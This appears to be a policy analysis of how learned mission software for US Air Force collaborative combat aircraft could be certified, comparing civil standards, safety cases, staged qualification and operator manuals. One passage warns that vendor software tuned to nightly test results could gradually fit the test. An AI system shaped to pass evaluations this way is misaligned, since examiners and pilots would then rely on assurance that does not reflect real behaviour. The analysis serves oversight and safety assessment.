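Civil standards for machine learning are unfinished, and the first major one will leave out both reinforcement learning and the most safety-critical functions. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and then stay fixed. Engineers can't use it if their hazard analysis calls for anything above level C on the civil assurance scale. Software that could steer a jet into a crewed fighter would ordinarily need level A.

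The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October the standard was still a draft with a target date of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. Even if both are published on time, the Air Force will probably choose its primary mission-software provider for Increment 1 before any joint standard covers reinforcement learning, the technique behind the best-known learned tactics.

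The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further. Its first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. They apply to systems that assist people or work alongside them. Public comments closed in March, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency had not yet responded to them as of September. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

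EASA's draft is the civil guidance closest to covering a CCA, but it cannot be used to approve one. European law puts military aircraft outside the agency's authority, and the agency does not regulate American ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA will initially refuse learned components at levels A and B. The Air Force may find EASA's questions more useful than its rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system should not do, whether their evidence covers edge cases, and how they will detect unexpected behaviour in service. It also warns that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates.

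The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general standards. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats systems that learn their abilities as a new challenge. In one early project, Collins Aerospace, which also makes Sidekick, used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to a pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins chose this function because a failure would do little harm, since the function is level D and the pilot can ignore the advice. Sidekick flies a jet, so the evidence for the altitude network would contribute little to its certification.

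The FAA also distinguishes "learned" software, which is fixed in service, from "learning" software, which keeps changing. It will start with learned software. A CCA policy that a vendor retrains every night falls between the two, because its weights would be fixed during each flight but might change as much over a month as those of software that learned in the air.

None of these civil efforts appears to test whether a tactical choice is good, and civil regulators have no reason to write such a test. The efforts could still help with the part of mission autonomy that finds other aircraft in sensor data, because that task has right answers.

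### Airworthiness criteria and safety cases

The Air Force could leave most of the tactics out of airworthiness review and write criteria only for the few learned functions that might cause an accident. AIAA's task force supports something similar. It found that meeting standard verification requirements can take a lot of effort without showing that a complex autonomous system is safe. It wants engineers to consider each check's "return on assurance", meaning how much confidence they gain for the effort. It also recommends pathfinder programmes, in which developers and certification authorities try out criteria for a particular class of autonomous aircraft.

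One such criterion might require a CCA to close on its leader at under 6 knots whenever the two are within 300 feet. The technical airworthiness authority could create 100,000 simulated joins, with different winds and data delays, and require the software to pass all of them. If the simulator is realistic, a clean result would be evidence that the software fails in fewer than about one in 33,000 joins. Engineers would repeat the test after any update that could affect formation flying. The test would work equally well for hand-written code, so the Air Force would not have to determine which parts of Hivemind are learned.

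AIAA's task force argues that a system with less design assurance can still be safe within carefully chosen operating limits. For example, a new version might have to stay two miles from crewed aircraft until it had passed the formation test. Such a limit would be fairly cheap, and the technical authority can already impose it. But it would not restrict targeting or any other tactical choice that doesn't endanger the flight.

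A safety case could cover more. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method of building safety cases for use with reinforcement learning, and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything. For a CCA, the top claim might be that the aircraft will not collide with its leader. Supporting claims might be that the reward penalised close passes, that the simulator reproduced real data delays, and that the finished policy passed tests it had not trained on. It is harder to make a safety case for a jet than for the wheeled vehicle, because the vehicle can stop.

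Assessors can use the argument to see which evidence an update has put in doubt. If the data link changed, they would have to recheck the claim about delays. If the network were retrained, they would have to recheck every claim that relied on tests of the earlier version. Computers could repeat the tests overnight, but a person independent of the vendor should then decide whether the argument still holds.

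Automating more of that judgement is risky. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management, then combining the scores into a weighted average out of 100. An average of 90 or more earns the top grade, "Optimal Assurance". If the weights were equal, software could earn that grade with 60 for verification and 100 for everything else. The paper tries the scheme on a system that tells military vehicles from civilian ones. The project had no structured way of handling updates after certification, and the system encountered vehicles that were missing from its training data. Both problems would matter more for a CCA.

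### A qualification for software replaced overnight

Staged qualification follows the Air Force's own comparison most closely. A version of the software would earn permissions one at a time, as a student pilot does. It might first fly alone in its own airspace, then with other CCAs, then with a crewed fighter, and finally take part in attacks that a human has approved. Examiners would grant each permission to a specific version.

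Examiners would test the new version in simulation before it flew. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate team keep a set of test data that the developers never see. The same approach would work for simulated sorties, but a vendor that received results every night and adjusted its software to them would gradually fit the software to the test, even without seeing the scenarios. The examiners would therefore need a steady supply of new scenarios, including some that imitate an enemy's latest tactics.

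An updated version need not repeat every test. Examiners could fly the old and new versions through the same 10,000 sorties and compare their behavior. The new version could keep its predecessor's permissions except where its behavior differed, and it would have to pass again to regain those. Completing all 10,000 sorties without a failure would support a failure rate below about one in 3,300 sorties. That is enough to justify a cautious first flight, perhaps by one aircraft with the old version ready to reload, but not to install the new version across the whole fleet and fly it beside crewed fighters the same day.

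Under this system, Jensen's unit could still fly an overnight fix the next day, but with restricted permissions, and crewed squadrons would get it later. The examiners should be independent of both the vendor and Jensen's unit, because a unit that asked for a fix will want it to pass. They would also have to retest simple tasks at every stage, since software that can run an intercept may still turn the wrong way at a boundary.

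Someone would first have to list the parts of a pilot's job that the software has taken over. ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) offers methods for making that list and for checking whether a system's authority matches its responsibilities. The guide can't be used to prove compliance with any rule, and it assumes one human pilot in command of one aircraft. Jensen expects that dozens of people may direct a single CCA at different points in a mission, so the list would also have to cover handovers between them.

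### Search's manuals for supervising agents

Search would prepare the people who command the software as well as the software. He proposes a manual for supervising agents on any type of aircraft, like the Air Force's existing cross-type manuals for flight testing and aeromedical evacuation. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent and express the risk as a probability. Simulators would supply a "heatmap" of the agent's reliability under different conditions, and operators would compare the day's conditions with those in training. A task would count as riskier if the operator was too busy to send commands as often as the agent might need them.

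Search has reviewed the three volumes of operating manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for CCAs, and he says operators still have no guidance on judging whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". He would not put that guidance in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is too general for that much detail. A shared manual would spare each fleet from rewriting its own manual after every software change. The reliability figures would still need recalculating, or operators would be relying on the record of a version that no longer flew.

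The manual would help with a patrol that cuts a corner or an intercept that looks odd, but not with a bad turn in close formation, where the pilot has about two seconds to react. Its probabilities would also have to come from someone else's tests, so it works better as an addition to the other remedies than as a replacement.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Who would judge it | Cost of an update |
|---|---|---|---|
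| Full software certification | Requirements, training records and tests for all the software | Technical airworthiness authority | Re-examining everything that retraining may have changed |
| Criteria for learned functions | Measured performance on specific flight hazards | Technical airworthiness authority | Repeating the tests for the affected functions |
| Safety case | An argument supported by test results | Independent assessors | Repeating tests, then reviewing the argument by hand |
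| Staged qualification | Unseen simulated sorties, then restricted flights | Examiners outside the vendor and the unit | A night of simulation and a period of limited permissions |
| Manuals for supervising agents | Reliability estimates by task and conditions | Operational commanders | Recalculating the estimates and briefing operators |

The most practical approach is probably to apply airworthiness criteria to collision hazards and staged qualification to everything else, and to give operators a manual listing what each version has passed. Full certification would provide more assurance, but no one knows how to do it for a learned policy. Requiring it now would mostly keep learned software out of the aircraft, which might satisfy some critics.

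### Slow certification also costs lives

In a war, pilots fly without a useful update for as long as reviewers hold it back. Jensen called the usual 10 to 15 years for delivering a new capability "ludicrous". An enemy that changes its jamming can make last month's software useless. If the CCAs stay on the ground, crewed fighters will have to fly the most dangerous missions.

This is a good objection, but its strength depends on the numbers. Suppose an air force is losing one pilot a day, and an update to its CCAs would cut the losses by 10 per cent. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the update has a flaw that would kill ten friendly pilots before anyone withdrew it. If the update flies untested, the expected loss from such a flaw is half a pilot. A 30-day review that caught every flaw would prevent that loss, but three pilots would die waiting for the update. An overnight test that caught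 only half of the flaws would save an expected quarter of a pilot and lose a tenth to the delay. On these figures, the commander should reject the long review and insist on the overnight test.

Military authorities already accept this kind of trade-off. AIAA's task force notes that they may weigh mission success against risks to their own people, bystanders and others in the airspace. But speed doesn't help if the new software is worse than the old. Browne and colleagues fear that the Air Force will end up with hollow capabilities by trusting autonomy that an enemy can easily fool, and pilots who relied on such aircraft would be in more danger than pilots without them.

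In peacetime, no pilots are lost during the 30-day review, so it is the better choice for the same update. The Air Force would also have to use peacetime to build the simulators, write the unseen scenarios and train the examiners, because a one-night test requires all of them to be ready.
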